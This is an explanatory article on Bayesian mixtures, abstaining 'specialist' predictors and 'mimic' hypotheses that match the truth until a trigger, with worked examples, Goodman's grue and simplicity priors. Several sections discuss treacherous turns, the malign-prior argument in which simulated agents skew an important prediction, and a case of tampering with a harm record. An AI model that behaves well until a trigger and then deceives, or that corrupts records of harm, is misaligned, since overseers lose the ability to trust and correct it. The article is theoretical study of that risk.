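# Abstaining specialists and hypotheses that copy the truth until a trigger

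## What does it mean for a hypothesis to keep its weight in a Bayesian mixture?

A Bayesian mixture is a predictor that averages the forecasts of many hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a weight in the average, which depends on how plausible it was at the start and how well it has predicted since. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture of every hypothesis that a computer program can express, which became a theoretical ideal for machine learning and a contested answer to the problem of induction. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, use the mixture as a model of a very powerful learner. One worry is that a hypothesis could predict well for a long time and then predict falsely on an occasion that matters. How serious this worry is depends a good deal on simple arithmetic about the weights.

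### The average and the update

Observations arrive one at a time, and before each one the predictor assigns a probability to every possible next observation. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, works with sequences of zeros and ones, into which many other learning problems can be translated. A full hypothesis is a rule that gives such probabilities after every possible history, so it never abstains. It need not look like a scientific theory. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, offer a fair coin and an ordered deck of cards as examples. The coin hypothesis gives heads probability one half whatever has happened so far. The deck hypothesis gives probability one to a single card, determined by the cards already dealt. Since predictions may depend on the history in any way, a hypothesis can predict one way for a thousand rounds and another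 way afterwards.

Every hypothesis starts with a positive prior weight, and the weights sum to one. The mixture's probability for an outcome is the average of the hypotheses' probabilities for it, each multiplied by its current weight. Once the outcome is in, every weight changes by the same rule:

new weight = old weight × (hypothesis's probability for the outcome) ÷ (mixture's probability for the outcome)

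The division keeps the sum of the weights at one. Suppose three hypotheses about rain each repeat their own forecast every day, and it rains on two days.

| Hypothesis | Probability of rain | Prior weight | Weight after day one | Weight after day two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.424 |
| Wet | 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| Dry | 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.034 |

On the first morning, the mixture's probability of rain is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. It rains, so Wet's weight is multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and Dry's by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. With these new weights, the mixture's probability of rain on the second morning is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.59. It rains again and the weights change again, but Wet's grows by a smaller factor because the mixture's forecast is now closer to Wet's.

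Even's row shows that a weight measures a hypothesis's success relative to the weighted average of all the hypotheses. On day one Even keeps its weight exactly, because it gave rain the same probability as the mixture did. On day two its forecast is the same and it rains again, but Even loses weight because the mixture now gives rain a higher probability. The mixture's probability cancels when we compare two hypotheses directly. The ratio of Wet's weight to Even's is multiplied by 0.8/0.5 each day, going from 0.5 to 0.8 to 1.28, and Dry has no effect on it.

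If a hypothesis gives probability zero to something that then happens, its weight is multiplied by zero, and no later success can restore it. Sterkenburg describes such a predictor as dropping out of the mixture.

### What the weight records

Log loss is the usual score here for comparing records over many rounds. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. If an event happens, a forecast that gave it probability 1 has a loss of 0, a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a forecast of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Log loss suits mixtures because probabilities multiply along a sequence, so the losses add. The mixture's probability for two rainy days is 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.295. Averaging the probabilities that the three hypotheses give to the whole sequence, weighted by their priors, gives the same number: 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.04.

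The basic guarantee follows from this second way of calculating. Write M(x) for the mixture's probability for a whole sequence x, H(x) for the probability that some full hypothesis gives it, and w for that hypothesis's prior weight. M(x) is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w × H(x), so

M(x) ≥ w × H(x)

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln H(x) + ln(1/w)

The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any full hypothesis with prior weight w by at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence runs. In the rain example, the mixture's loss after two days is 1.22 and Wet's is 0.45, a gap of 0.77. Wet's prior weight is one quarter, so the bound is ln 4, or 1.39.

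After repeated updates, a hypothesis's current weight is its prior weight times H(x)/M(x). The logarithm of (current weight ÷ prior weight) is therefore the amount by which the hypothesis has beaten the mixture in total log loss. Wet's weight has gone from 0.25 to 0.542, and ln(0.542/0.25) is 0.77, which matches the gap in total log loss. So a hypothesis keeps its weight over a stretch of rounds when its total loss over the stretch equals the mixture's. It can fall behind for a while and recover, provided it never gives probability zero to what happens. The bound follows because no weight can rise above one, so a hypothesis with prior weight w can't get more than ln(1/w) ahead of the mixture.

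Sterkenburg proves the bound for every finite sequence, with no assumption about where the data come from, so it appeals to people who doubt that any of their hypotheses is true. Koolen and de Rooij (2008), in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, use the same mixture to combine "experts", which are predictors of any origin, under the slogan "we do not understand the data". They also point out that the mixture never assigns the data a higher probability than the best expert does, so a plain mixture gets close to its best member but cannot surpass it.

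### When the truth is among the hypotheses

Solomonoff's own result bounds the mixture's distance from the truth. Unlike the bound above, it assumes that one hypothesis in the mixture, the truth, generates the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in each round is the mixture's expected log loss minus the truth's, with both expectations taken under the truth's probabilities. It is zero when the mixture and the truth give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Averaging the earlier inequality over all the sequences that the truth could generate shows that the expected divergence, summed over all rounds, is at most ln(1/w), where w is now the prior weight of the truth. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, traces this result to Solomonoff's work of 1978.

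If the truth starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the expected total is at most 6.9 over an infinite future. An infinite sum of non-negative numbers can be finite only if the numbers shrink towards zero, and with probability one the mixture's predictions do converge to the truth's. Rathmanner and Hutter give a version for a deterministic truth that is easier to picture. In that version, the probabilities the mixture puts on observations that do not occur add up to at most ln(1/w) over all time. These results limit the total but do not determine how it is spread across rounds.

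Hutter distinguishes between the two kinds of guarantee. The first compares the mixture with its own members and holds on any sequence. The second compares the mixture with the process that generates the data. It holds only in expectation, and only if that process is among the members, in which case the learning problem is called "realizable".

Rathmanner and Hutter call this the only restriction on the class of hypotheses, and they advise choosing the smallest class that meets it, since every additional hypothesis takes weight from the others. But with equal weights, doubling the number of hypotheses adds only ln 2, about 0.69, to the bound. This small increase is a reason to include every hypothesis one can describe, and the natural limit is the class of all computable hypotheses, those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

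This guarantee has two limits. It assumes that a computable process generates the world's data, which Sterkenburg finds hard to evaluate, and no computable predictor can satisfy it in full generality. The argument for the second limit goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence in which each next bit is one that the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. This sequence is computable, yet the predictor loses at least 0.69 on every round, so its total loss grows without limit. If the predictor's hypotheses had included the rule for this sequence, the bound would have capped that total. Every computable mixture therefore leaves out some computable truths. Solomonoff's mixture includes them all, but it is not computable.

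### The simplicity prior

With infinitely many hypotheses, the weights cannot all be equal. The simplicity prior gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, give each hypothesis the weight 2 to the power of minus K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on a universal computer, a machine that can simulate every other. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs ten bits more than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding one. Solomonoff's universal prior is, up to a constant factor, the mixture with these weights. The bound on total expected divergence then becomes K × ln 2, where K is now the length for the true hypothesis.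 If the truth takes 100 bits to specify, the mixture's total expected log loss exceeds the truth's by at most about 69. For a deterministic truth, the number of mistakes is of the order of K.

Sterkenburg questions how much the preference for simplicity contributes to convergence. The convergence result requires only that every hypothesis have some positive weight, so a prior that favoured long programs, as far as that is possible, would give convergence too. Program lengths also depend on the choice of universal computer. For any two machines the difference in length is bounded, because each can simulate the other with a program of fixed length. But that bound can be arbitrarily large, and for a particular sequence a suitable choice of machines can produce any difference. Comparisons of starting weights therefore depend on the machine, and the claim that one program is ten bits longer than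 another is definite only after someone has chosen it.

### Two worries about good records

A treacherous turn is when a system behaves well during learning, then harmfully once it can succeed. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski uses the term for a system that appears to perform well in training and then, after deployment, competently pursues goals that nobody intended. Many definitions also require deliberate deception. Demski leaves that out, which makes the idea easier to state for a mixture, where it means predictions that are good up to some point and bad after it. He adds that plain accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure, because a system that rarely makes errors can still make one when it does the most damage.

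A malign prior gives much weight to hypotheses containing agents who shape predictions for their own ends. Paul Christiano proposed the idea, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops it in detail. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of those universes. These beings may realise that their behaviour affects someone else's Solomonoff mixture, predict that person's observations accurately to gain influence, and then skew a prediction that bears on an important decision. Whether such programs could carry much weight is disputed. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than he once did, but still guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. Commenters on his post disagree about whether Solomonoff's error bound already rules out the threat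 from a hypothesis that predicts accurately until an important decision.

The trigger is the moment at which the false predictions begin. To do any harm then, the hypothesis must still have enough weight to move the average, perhaps after millions of rounds in which the truth has predicted as well as anything can. It could keep that weight by giving the same probabilities as the truth in every round before the trigger. Or it could give no probabilities at all until the trigger, as the "specialists" or "sleeping experts" of learning theory do. The update rule above doesn't cover that case, because there is no probability to put in the numerator. Writers on treacherous turns and malign priors often speak of a hypothesis that "waits", which could mean either abstaining or predicting what is true.

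## How does a specialist keep its weight by abstaining?

Researchers introduced abstention for predictors that are competent only in some situations. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) gives the example of sorting news articles into categories such as politics or sport by the words in them. The articles may contain 100,000 different words, most of which are relevant to only a few articles. A natural design has one predictor for each word or combination of words, which predicts when its word or combination appears and abstains otherwise. The paper calls such a predictor a specialist. A specialist is awake in the rounds where it predicts and asleep in the others, so a full hypothesis is a specialist that is always awake.

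Specialists may also abstain for practical reasons. *Putting Bayes to sleep* (Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth, 2012) mentions human forecasters who are unreachable or too expensive, and algorithms that run out of memory. Avrim Blum, who first proposed the framework, assumed that some specialists never make a mistake and that at least one of these is awake in every round. Freund and colleagues drop this assumption and let an adversary choose which specialists are awake, what they predict and the outcomes, so their guarantee holds on any sequence. Specialists don't have to be competent when awake, so the same arithmetic covers an abstainer, a specialist that sleeps until its trigger and then predicts falsely.

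### The algorithm

Specialists start with prior weights, just as full hypotheses do, and each round has four steps:

1. Divide the weight of each awake specialist by the total weight of those awake. The result is its vote.
2. Predict with the average of the awake specialists' probabilities, weighted by their votes.
3. When the outcome is in, multiply each awake specialist's weight by its own probability for the outcome, divided by the mixture's.
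4. Leave the weights of the sleepers as they are.

We can add a third predictor, Storm, to Even and Wet, two of the rain hypotheses from the previous section. Storm predicts only when the barometer is falling, and then it gives rain a probability of 0.9. The barometer is steady on the first day and falls on the second, and it rains on both days.

| Predictor | Prior weight | Forecast, day one | Weight after day one | Forecast, day two | Weight after day two |
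|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.5 | 0.298 |
| Wet | 0.250 | 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.381 |
| Storm | 0.250 | asleep | 0.250 | 0.9 | 0.321 |
| Mixture | | 0.6 | | 0.7 | |

On day one the awake weight is 0.75, so Even has a vote of two thirds and Wet a vote of one third, and the forecast is 0.6. After the rain, weight moves from Even to Wet, but their total stays at 0.75. Storm would still have its 0.25 after a million days of steady pressure, however well or badly the others had predicted. On day two all three are awake and the ordinary update applies.

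### Abstaining is copying the mixture

Step 4 looks like an exception to Bayes's rule, but it follows from the rule once we give the sleepers the right predictions. Koolen and colleagues credit this idea to Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*. Suppose that each sleeper predicts whatever the mixture predicts. This sounds circular, since the mixture is an average that includes the sleepers. Write A for the total weight of the awake specialists, q for the weighted average of their probabilities for some outcome, and p for the mixture's probability for it. Then

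p = A × q + (1 − A) × p

and subtracting the last term from both sides leaves A × p = A × q. If anyone is awake, A is positive and the only solution is p = q. An ordinary average over everybody, with the sleepers copying the result, therefore gives the same forecast as an average over the awake specialists alone. On day one, for instance, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 is 0.6.

The weights also agree. The ordinary update multiplies a sleeper's weight by p/p, which is one, and an awake specialist's weight by that specialist's probability divided by p, as in step 3. If the two procedures start a round with the same weights, they make the same forecast and end the round with the same weights, so they agree in every later round. The specialist algorithm is therefore an ordinary Bayesian mixture in which every sleeper copies the mixture's forecast.

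If no specialist is awake, A is zero and every forecast solves the equation, so the forecast has to be chosen some other way. Chernov and Vovk allow any choice. This case never arises in a mixture with at least one full hypothesis.

A full hypothesis keeps its weight only if it predicts about as well as the average of its rivals, while a sleeper keeps its weight regardless of the data. The algorithm treats a sleeper as if it had made the mixture's prediction, so the sleeper can't gain weight even when the others predict badly. On day one, for example, Storm is treated as if it had given rain a probability of 0.6, although Wet gave it 0.8 and it rained. Koolen and colleagues compare abstaining to staying at home in an election, which amounts to endorsing the result the voters choose.

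The forecast a sleeper copies depends on the other members. Adding a fourth rain hypothesis would change the forecast on day one, and so change the forecast the algorithm credits to Storm. We therefore can't write the completed version of Storm as a rule about rain alone, so we have to ask separately whether Solomonoff's mixture already contains such hypotheses.

Chernov and Vovk derived specialists from a more general problem, in which the learner is compared with each expert using that expert's own loss function. A sleeper is an expert whose loss function is zero for every forecast in that round, so the round doesn't change the difference between the learner's total loss and the sleeper's. Their version also covers other scores, such as squared error, for which the learner can combine forecasts with a similar guarantee.

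Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2026), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II*, use abstention to preserve weights when combining eleven temperature forecasts at 33 French weather stations. Four of the forecasts are deliberately biased. They are the low and high quantiles of a set of simulations, which are too cold or too warm on most days but are sometimes the only good forecasts in a cold spell or a heatwave. When these four predicted every day, their weights soon fell close to zero, so they were of little use when an unusual day arrived. Pfitzner and colleagues therefore make them abstain by default. A separate machine-learning model estimates the error that the combination would make without them. It activates the two cold forecasts if it estimates that the combination would be at least half a degree too warm, and the two warm ones if at least half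 a degree too cold.

In tests on data from 2020 to 2023, the root mean squared error fell from 1.24 °C to 1.21 °C, and the improvement was statistically significant for 36% of the combinations of station and forecast range. These gains are small, though the original method already did better than the best single forecast. The weights changed much more. Even after many days on which they would have been badly wrong, the biased forecasts had far larger weights when awake than when they predicted every day. At Chamonix in December 2021, when every forecast except the two cold ones was too warm, the combination could immediately give the cold ones a large weight. They still lose weight whenever the model wakes them on the wrong day.

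### The guarantee for the rounds when a specialist is awake

Since sleeping leaves a weight alone, a specialist's current weight is its prior weight w multiplied by one factor for each round in which it was awake. Each factor is the specialist's probability for what happened, divided by the mixture's. No weight can exceed one, so the product of these factors can't exceed 1/w. Taking logarithms turns the product into a difference between losses:

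mixture's log loss − specialist's log loss ≤ ln(1/w), counting only the rounds when the specialist was awake

Storm has been awake once. That day the mixture's loss was 0.36 and Storm's was 0.11. The difference of 0.25 is within the bound of ln 4, or 1.39. For a full hypothesis every round counts, so the inequality is the ordinary bound from the previous section.

The mixture has to meet this standard for every specialist at once, each on its own set of rounds. Freund and colleagues compare the mixture with groups of specialists, because the usual comparison with the single best predictor over the whole sequence makes no sense when there may be no specialist awake in every round. Each specialist gets a comparison weight u, and these weights can take any values that sum to one. The mixture's excess loss over each specialist is summed over the rounds when that specialist is awake. The average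 of these sums, weighted by u, is at most the sum of u × ln(u/w), where w is a specialist's prior weight. With N specialists of equal prior weight and an equally weighted comparison group of K of them, the bound is ln(N/K). If exactly one of the K is awake in each round, the mixture's total excess loss over the group for the whole sequence is at most K × ln(N/K).

These inequalities limit how much worse the mixture can do than a specialist, but they don't directly limit how much a specialist can harm the mixture. An abstainer that predicts falsely at its trigger incurs a large loss there, so a mixture that did equally badly would easily satisfy the abstainer's inequality. Any protection must come from applying the same inequality to a good predictor. If the truth is in the mixture, it is awake in every round, and the mixture's total excess loss over it is at most ln(1/w) for the truth's w,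 no matter how many abstainers wake up or when.

### Why predicting 50:50 is no substitute

We could turn a specialist into a full hypothesis by having it give each outcome a probability of one half whenever it would otherwise abstain. But the mixture would score that forecast like any other, so the specialist could lose weight. In the previous section, Even lost weight by repeating this forecast while it kept raining.

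Suppose a magician uses one trick on odd-numbered coin flips, which makes the coin land heads with probability 0.6, and another on even-numbered flips, which makes it always land heads. Ann knows only the odd trick, and Ben knows only the even one. If they start with equal weights and each forecasts 50:50 on flips whose trick they don't know, the mixture's first forecast is 0.55, the average of Ann's correct 0.6 and Ben's uninformed 0.5.

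The mixture's forecasts for odd flips get worse as the weights change. On every even flip, Ben gives probability 1 to what happens and Ann gives 0.5, so her weight halves relative to his. An odd flip multiplies her relative weight by 1.2 if it lands heads and by 0.8 if it lands tails. After ten flips, with three heads among the five odd ones, Ben's weight is about 29 times Ann's and the mixture's forecast for the next odd flip is 0.503. From then on it treats the odd coin as practically fair, which adds about 0.02 to its expected log loss on each odd flip, and the total grows without limit. The ordinary bound still holds, but it compares the mixture with the best single member, which here is Ben with his 50:50 guesses on odd flips. Neither friend knows how to predict both the odd and the even flips.

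If the friends abstain instead, only Ann is awake on odd flips and only Ben on even ones. The mixture's forecast alternates between 0.6 and 1 from the start. Neither weight changes, because when only one specialist is awake, the mixture's forecast is the same as that specialist's.

We can also get this result by building full hypotheses from pairs of friends, one for the odd flips and one for the even. Ten friends make 100 ordered pairs, including those that use the same friend twice. If one pair knows both tricks, the mixture of pairs has an excess loss of at most ln 100, or 4.6. The specialist version needs only twenty predictors, because each friend appears once for odd flips and once for even. The group bound with N = 20 and K = 2 is 2 × ln 10, also 4.6, and the two methods make identical forecasts. With three kinds of flip, there would be 1,000 triples but only thirty specialists.

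If an abstainer with a distant trigger predicted 50:50 instead of abstaining until then, it would lose far more weight than Ann. Over a hundred rounds that the truth predicts with certainty, its weight relative to the truth's would fall by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, leaving it with almost no weight by the time of the trigger.

### The price of a schedule

Ann and Ben have schedules known in advance. Koolen and colleagues study the harder case, in which different models predict well in different stretches of the data and nobody knows when the changes will happen. They make one specialist for every combination of a model and a pattern of waking and sleeping, and spread the prior weight over the patterns. Under one natural prior, each specialist has a small fixed chance of waking or falling asleep in each round. There are far too many patterns to track separately, but this prior reduces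 the weights to two for each model, one for awake and one for asleep.

The mixture then has a long memory. A model that did well in an early stretch can abstain during the next one, keep its weight, and recover quickly when its conditions return. An algorithm that Olivier Bousquet and Manfred Warmuth published in 2001 achieved a similar memory by mixing a little of all its past weights into its current ones. It had no known Bayesian justification until Koolen and colleagues showed that a mixture of specialists with a suitable prior over patterns makes exactly the same predictions.

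Each pattern of sleeping and waking adds to the bound, because its share of the prior is part of w. Suppose a specialist starts asleep and has a chance of one in a thousand of waking in each round. The pattern that sleeps for exactly 1,000 rounds and then wakes has a prior probability of about 0.00037, which adds 7.9 to ln(1/w). When one model takes over from another, the bound includes one term for the time at which the first specialist falls asleep and another for the time at which the second wakes. Koolen and colleagues show that these two terms explain a factor of two in the error bound that had puzzled earlier writers. An abstainer's prior weight is likewise reduced once for its trigger, before the first round, and it loses no more weight while it waits.

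### What a specialist does while it sleeps

A specialist that learns from data may have changed by the time it wakes, unlike one that never learns, such as Storm. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Freezing and Sleeping*, distinguish three cases.

A frozen specialist stops entirely and later resumes where it left off. In Koolen and van Erven's example, a predictor of the images in a television show should be frozen during commercial breaks. A second kind keeps time without seeing the data. If we switch to another channel for a while, the show continues, and the predictor should resume at the point the show has reached. Koolen and van Erven call only this kind "sleeping", although most of the literature uses the word for any abstention. A third kind receives all the data and learns from it but makes no predictions.

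Freezing a predictor while it is asleep can lead to very different predictions from letting it keep updating. Suppose a predictor follows Laplace's rule, which gives a one the probability (ones seen + 1) ÷ (observations seen + 2). The data are ten ones, then ten zeros, then more ones, and the predictor is awake only for the ones. If it is frozen during the zeros, it starts the last block by giving a one the probability 11/12, or about 0.92. If it updates on the zeros, it starts with 11/22, or 0.5. Updating hurts here because the zeros belong to a different pattern. When all the data follow one pattern, updating throughout improves the predictions because the predictor has more data to learn from.

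A specialist's weight stays fixed during sleep whether it is frozen, keeps time or watches the data, but these differences affect which triggers are possible. A frozen specialist can't detect its trigger, so something outside has to wake it, as the adversary does in the game of Freund and colleagues. One that keeps time can wake in a round fixed in advance. Only a watcher can wake in response to something in the data, or base its first prediction on everything that has happened since it fell asleep. In the malign-prior argument, the trigger is an important decision whose date may not be known in advance, so a specialist that abstained until then would usually have to be a watcher.

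## How does a hypothesis keep its weight by copying the truth?

A full hypothesis can't abstain, so its weight depends on its predictions in every round. A mimic is a full hypothesis that predicts exactly as the truth does until its trigger and then predicts falsely. Write t(x | h) for the probability that the truth gives to the next observation x after the history h, and m(x | h) for the mimic's probability. Then

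m(x | h) = t(x | h) for every x and every history h before the trigger

and at the trigger the two differ. A full hypothesis receives the whole history, so its trigger can be a date or a pattern in the data.

### A constant ratio and a rising weight

Each observation multiplies the ratio of the mimic's weight to the truth's by m(x | h)/t(x | h). Before the trigger, the mimic and the truth assign the same probability to every observation, so this factor is one. The ratio therefore stays at r, the mimic's prior weight divided by the truth's, however late the trigger comes. The other hypotheses in the mixture cannot affect this ratio.

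The mimic's absolute weight rises as the other hypotheses lose weight. Suppose the truth starts with a weight of 0.01 and the mimic with 0.002, so r is 0.2. The other hypotheses share the remaining 0.988 and give every outcome a probability of one half, while the truth and the mimic predict each outcome with certainty.

| Rounds so far | Rivals | Truth | Mimic | Mimic ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
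| 0 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.720 | 0.233 | 0.047 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.771 | 0.154 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.2 |

Once the rivals have lost practically all their weight, the truth's weight and the mimic's sum to one. The mimic's weight is still r times the truth's, so the truth has 1/(1 + r) and the mimic has r/(1 + r), which is one sixth here. Both weights have grown about 83-fold, whereas an abstainer with a prior weight of 0.002 would still have 0.002.

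The limit depends only on r. If the truth had started with a weight of one in a billion and the mimic with a fifth of that, the rivals would have taken longer to lose their weight, but the mimic would still have ended up with one sixth of the total. If several mimics copy the truth over the same stretch, the formula gives their combined weight when r is their total prior weight divided by the truth's.

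### Why no hypothesis can expect to gain on the truth

With luck, another full hypothesis could do better than a mimic and reach its trigger with a higher ratio than it started with, but its expected ratio is never higher than its starting one. Let g(x | h) be the probabilities of any hypothesis. If the truth generates the data, outcome x occurs with probability t(x | h) and multiplies the ratio by g(x | h)/t(x | h). The expected factor is the sum of t × g/t over the outcomes that are possible under the truth. The t cancels, leaving the sum of the hypothesis's own probabilities for those outcomes, which is at most one. The ratio is therefore a non-negative supermartingale, which is a non-negative quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives the same short proof for the odds against a true statistical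 model.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and a hypothesis says 0.8. Heads multiplies the hypothesis's ratio to the truth by 1.33 and tails multiplies it by 0.5, so the expected factor is 0.6 × 1.33 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1. The ratio still shrinks in a typical run, while rare runs with many heads keep the average from falling. Three heads and two tails leave the ratio at 0.59 of its starting value, and five more flips with the same split leave it at 0.35.

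Ville's inequality (1939) limits how much such luck can achieve. For any c greater than one, the probability that the ratio ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. This bound covers the whole infinite future, so it doesn't loosen the longer a hypothesis lasts. Ville called the result the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). A gambler who starts with one unit of money and makes fair bets has little chance of ever winning the casino's entire capital. Similarly, a hypothesis in the mixture that disagrees with the truth has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever raising the ratio a thousandfold.

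The argument also works for all the rivals pooled together. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's weight never falls below δ times its prior value. For example, if the truth starts with a weight of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that its weight never drops below 0.0005, however many hypotheses the mixture contains.

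Bengio and colleagues also construct a case in which a lucky gain is permanent. The truth gives the first observation probability δ of being a 1, while a rival hypothesis gives it probability 1. Both give each outcome probability one half from the second observation onwards. If δ is 0.01, the rival is ruled out 99 times in a hundred. In the remaining case its ratio rises a hundredfold and stays there, because further observations can't change the ratio between two hypotheses that make identical predictions. So a hypothesis could make one lucky guess, copy the truth from then on, and reach its trigger well above r.

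While a mimic copies the truth's predictions, the ratio of its weight to the truth's stays the same. Whenever a full hypothesis predicts differently from the truth, the expected logarithm of this ratio falls by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, so copying is the only way for a full hypothesis to be certain of keeping its ratio.

### What a deviation costs

At the trigger, the factor m/t is no longer one. The table lists its value for several deviations about a single event, and the expected increase in log loss for each.

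| Truth's probability | Mimic's probability | Factor if the event happens | Factor if it doesn't | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 99 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | cannot occur | infinite |

In the last row, the mimic puts all its probability on a false outcome, so a single observation removes it for good. In the row above, the mimic usually keeps about a hundredth of its ratio. If it had a weight of one sixth, it would fall to about 0.002, and a second deviation of the same kind would bring it to about 0.00002. A mimic that leaves a little probability on the true outcome can therefore keep some weight after it deviates, but it has much less for any later deviation. These losses come after the outcome is observed, so they don't reduce the mimic's weight in the forecast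 it has just distorted.

Small shifts reduce the mimic's ratio far less. If the mimic moves an even-odds forecast by one percentage point, its ratio falls by 2% half the time and rises by 2% the other half. The expected drop in the ratio's natural log grows roughly with the square of the shift, so it is about a hundred times larger for a ten-point shift than for a one-point shift. The same shift causes a larger expected drop when the true probability is near 0 or 1. Changing a probability from 1% to 2% causes an expected drop of 0.003, about sixteen times the drop from changing 50% to 51%.

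Even tiny shifts add up when they are repeated. Five thousand one-point shifts are expected to add one unit of log loss in total, which typically leaves the hypothesis with about 37% of its ratio. After a million shifts, the typical ratio has fallen by a factor of about 10^87. Bengio and colleagues show that the truth's weight tends to one when observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and each hypothesis is a different fixed distribution. Any difference from the truth then recurs in every round. This result doesn't apply to a mimic, because its predictions change. It can match the truth for a million rounds and differ in the next.

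A hypothesis loses weight for deviating from the truth only if the learner observes the outcome. Bengio and colleagues describe two hypotheses about a variable meant to show whether an AI system's action caused harm. Under the first, the variable is positive when harm has occurred, and under the second, when someone records that it has. The two agree as long as the recording works. If it fails, the learner sees the false record and weight moves towards the second hypothesis, although the learner's users wanted the first. The second hypothesis is strictly the truth here, because it describes what generates the data, but the example shows that two hypotheses can agree until a trigger without anyone having designed them to. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering with the record as a harm in its own right, so that a system could try to avoid the first instance of tampering.

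### Goodman's grue

The earliest well-known mimic comes from philosophy. In *A Query on Confirmation*, Nelson Goodman (1946) imagined drawing one marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to VE day, the end of the war in Europe. Every marble is red, so we expect the next one to be red. Now let "S" mean "drawn by VE day and red, or drawn later and not red". All ninety-nine marbles are also S, but nobody expects the hundredth to be S, because then it could not be red. Under the theories of confirmation that Goodman was criticising, the ninety-nine draws support both predictions equally.

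In 1955 he replaced the marbles with emeralds and the letter with a word. Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. No emerald has to change colour to be grue. If all emeralds are green, then "all emeralds are grue" is a mimic whose trigger is the date. If they were all grue, "all emeralds are green" would be the mimic. The observations before the date would be the same in both cases, so a learner can't tell from them which hypothesis is the mimic.

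The trigger can be something other than a date. Goodman's article has a second version of S with no order in time, in which S means "red and not marble 100, or not red and marble 100". The trigger here is one particular object, so a rule against hypotheses that mention dates wouldn't exclude all mimics. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, similarly argues that Goodman needed only one minimal example to expose the problem, so an answer that works just for grue doesn't solve it.

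Grue follows the same arithmetic as the constant ratio. Sober points out in *No Model, No Inference* that "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both imply that every emerald examined so far is green. They give this evidence the same probability, so any difference in their probabilities afterwards comes from their priors. Sober argues that green emeralds raise the probability of both hypotheses, and raise that of green more only if it was higher to begin with, whereas Goodman held that they confirm only the green hypothesis. In the table above, the truth gains 0.82 in weight and the mimic 0.16, all of it lost by the rivals.

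Philosophers before Goodman knew that a past pattern can continue in many ways. Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, says that Goodman added an argument from symmetry. Call things "bleen" if they are blue when examined before the date and green otherwise. We can then define green from grue and bleen just as we define grue from green and blue, so any reason to prefer green would seem to have a matching reason to prefer grue. Norton rejects this argument, but even without it, the ratio between two hypotheses' weights stays constant as long as they have made the same predictions.

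### What a simplicity prior does and doesn't settle

One reply is that grue is more complicated. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with two toy Python programs. The program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while the one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes six, because it has to count the zeros before switching. If the second description is d bits longer than the first, the simplicity prior sets r at 2^−d. With thirty extra bits, for example, the mimic's weight is at most about a billionth.

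The simplicity prior favours the truth over any mimic with a longer description, even before the first observation. It doesn't exclude the mimic, because 2^−d is never zero, and data from before the trigger can't further lower the ratio of the mimic's weight to the truth's. A distant trigger doesn't always need a long description. An arbitrary round among the first million takes about twenty bits to specify, but some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have short descriptions.

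The lengths depend on the language. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) restates Goodman's reply that a speaker who had "grue" and "bleen" but no words for green and blue would have to describe green emeralds as grue before the date and bleen afterwards. For that speaker, "All emeralds are grue" would be the shorter hypothesis. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists this dependence on language among the unsolved problems of Solomonoff's theory. Neth calls a universal computer "gruesome" if its shortest program for zeros followed by ones is shorter than its shortest program for zeros alone. On such a machine, d is negative and the mimic starts with more weight than the truth. Neth argues that the theory contains no principled reason to prefer a natural machine to a gruesome one.

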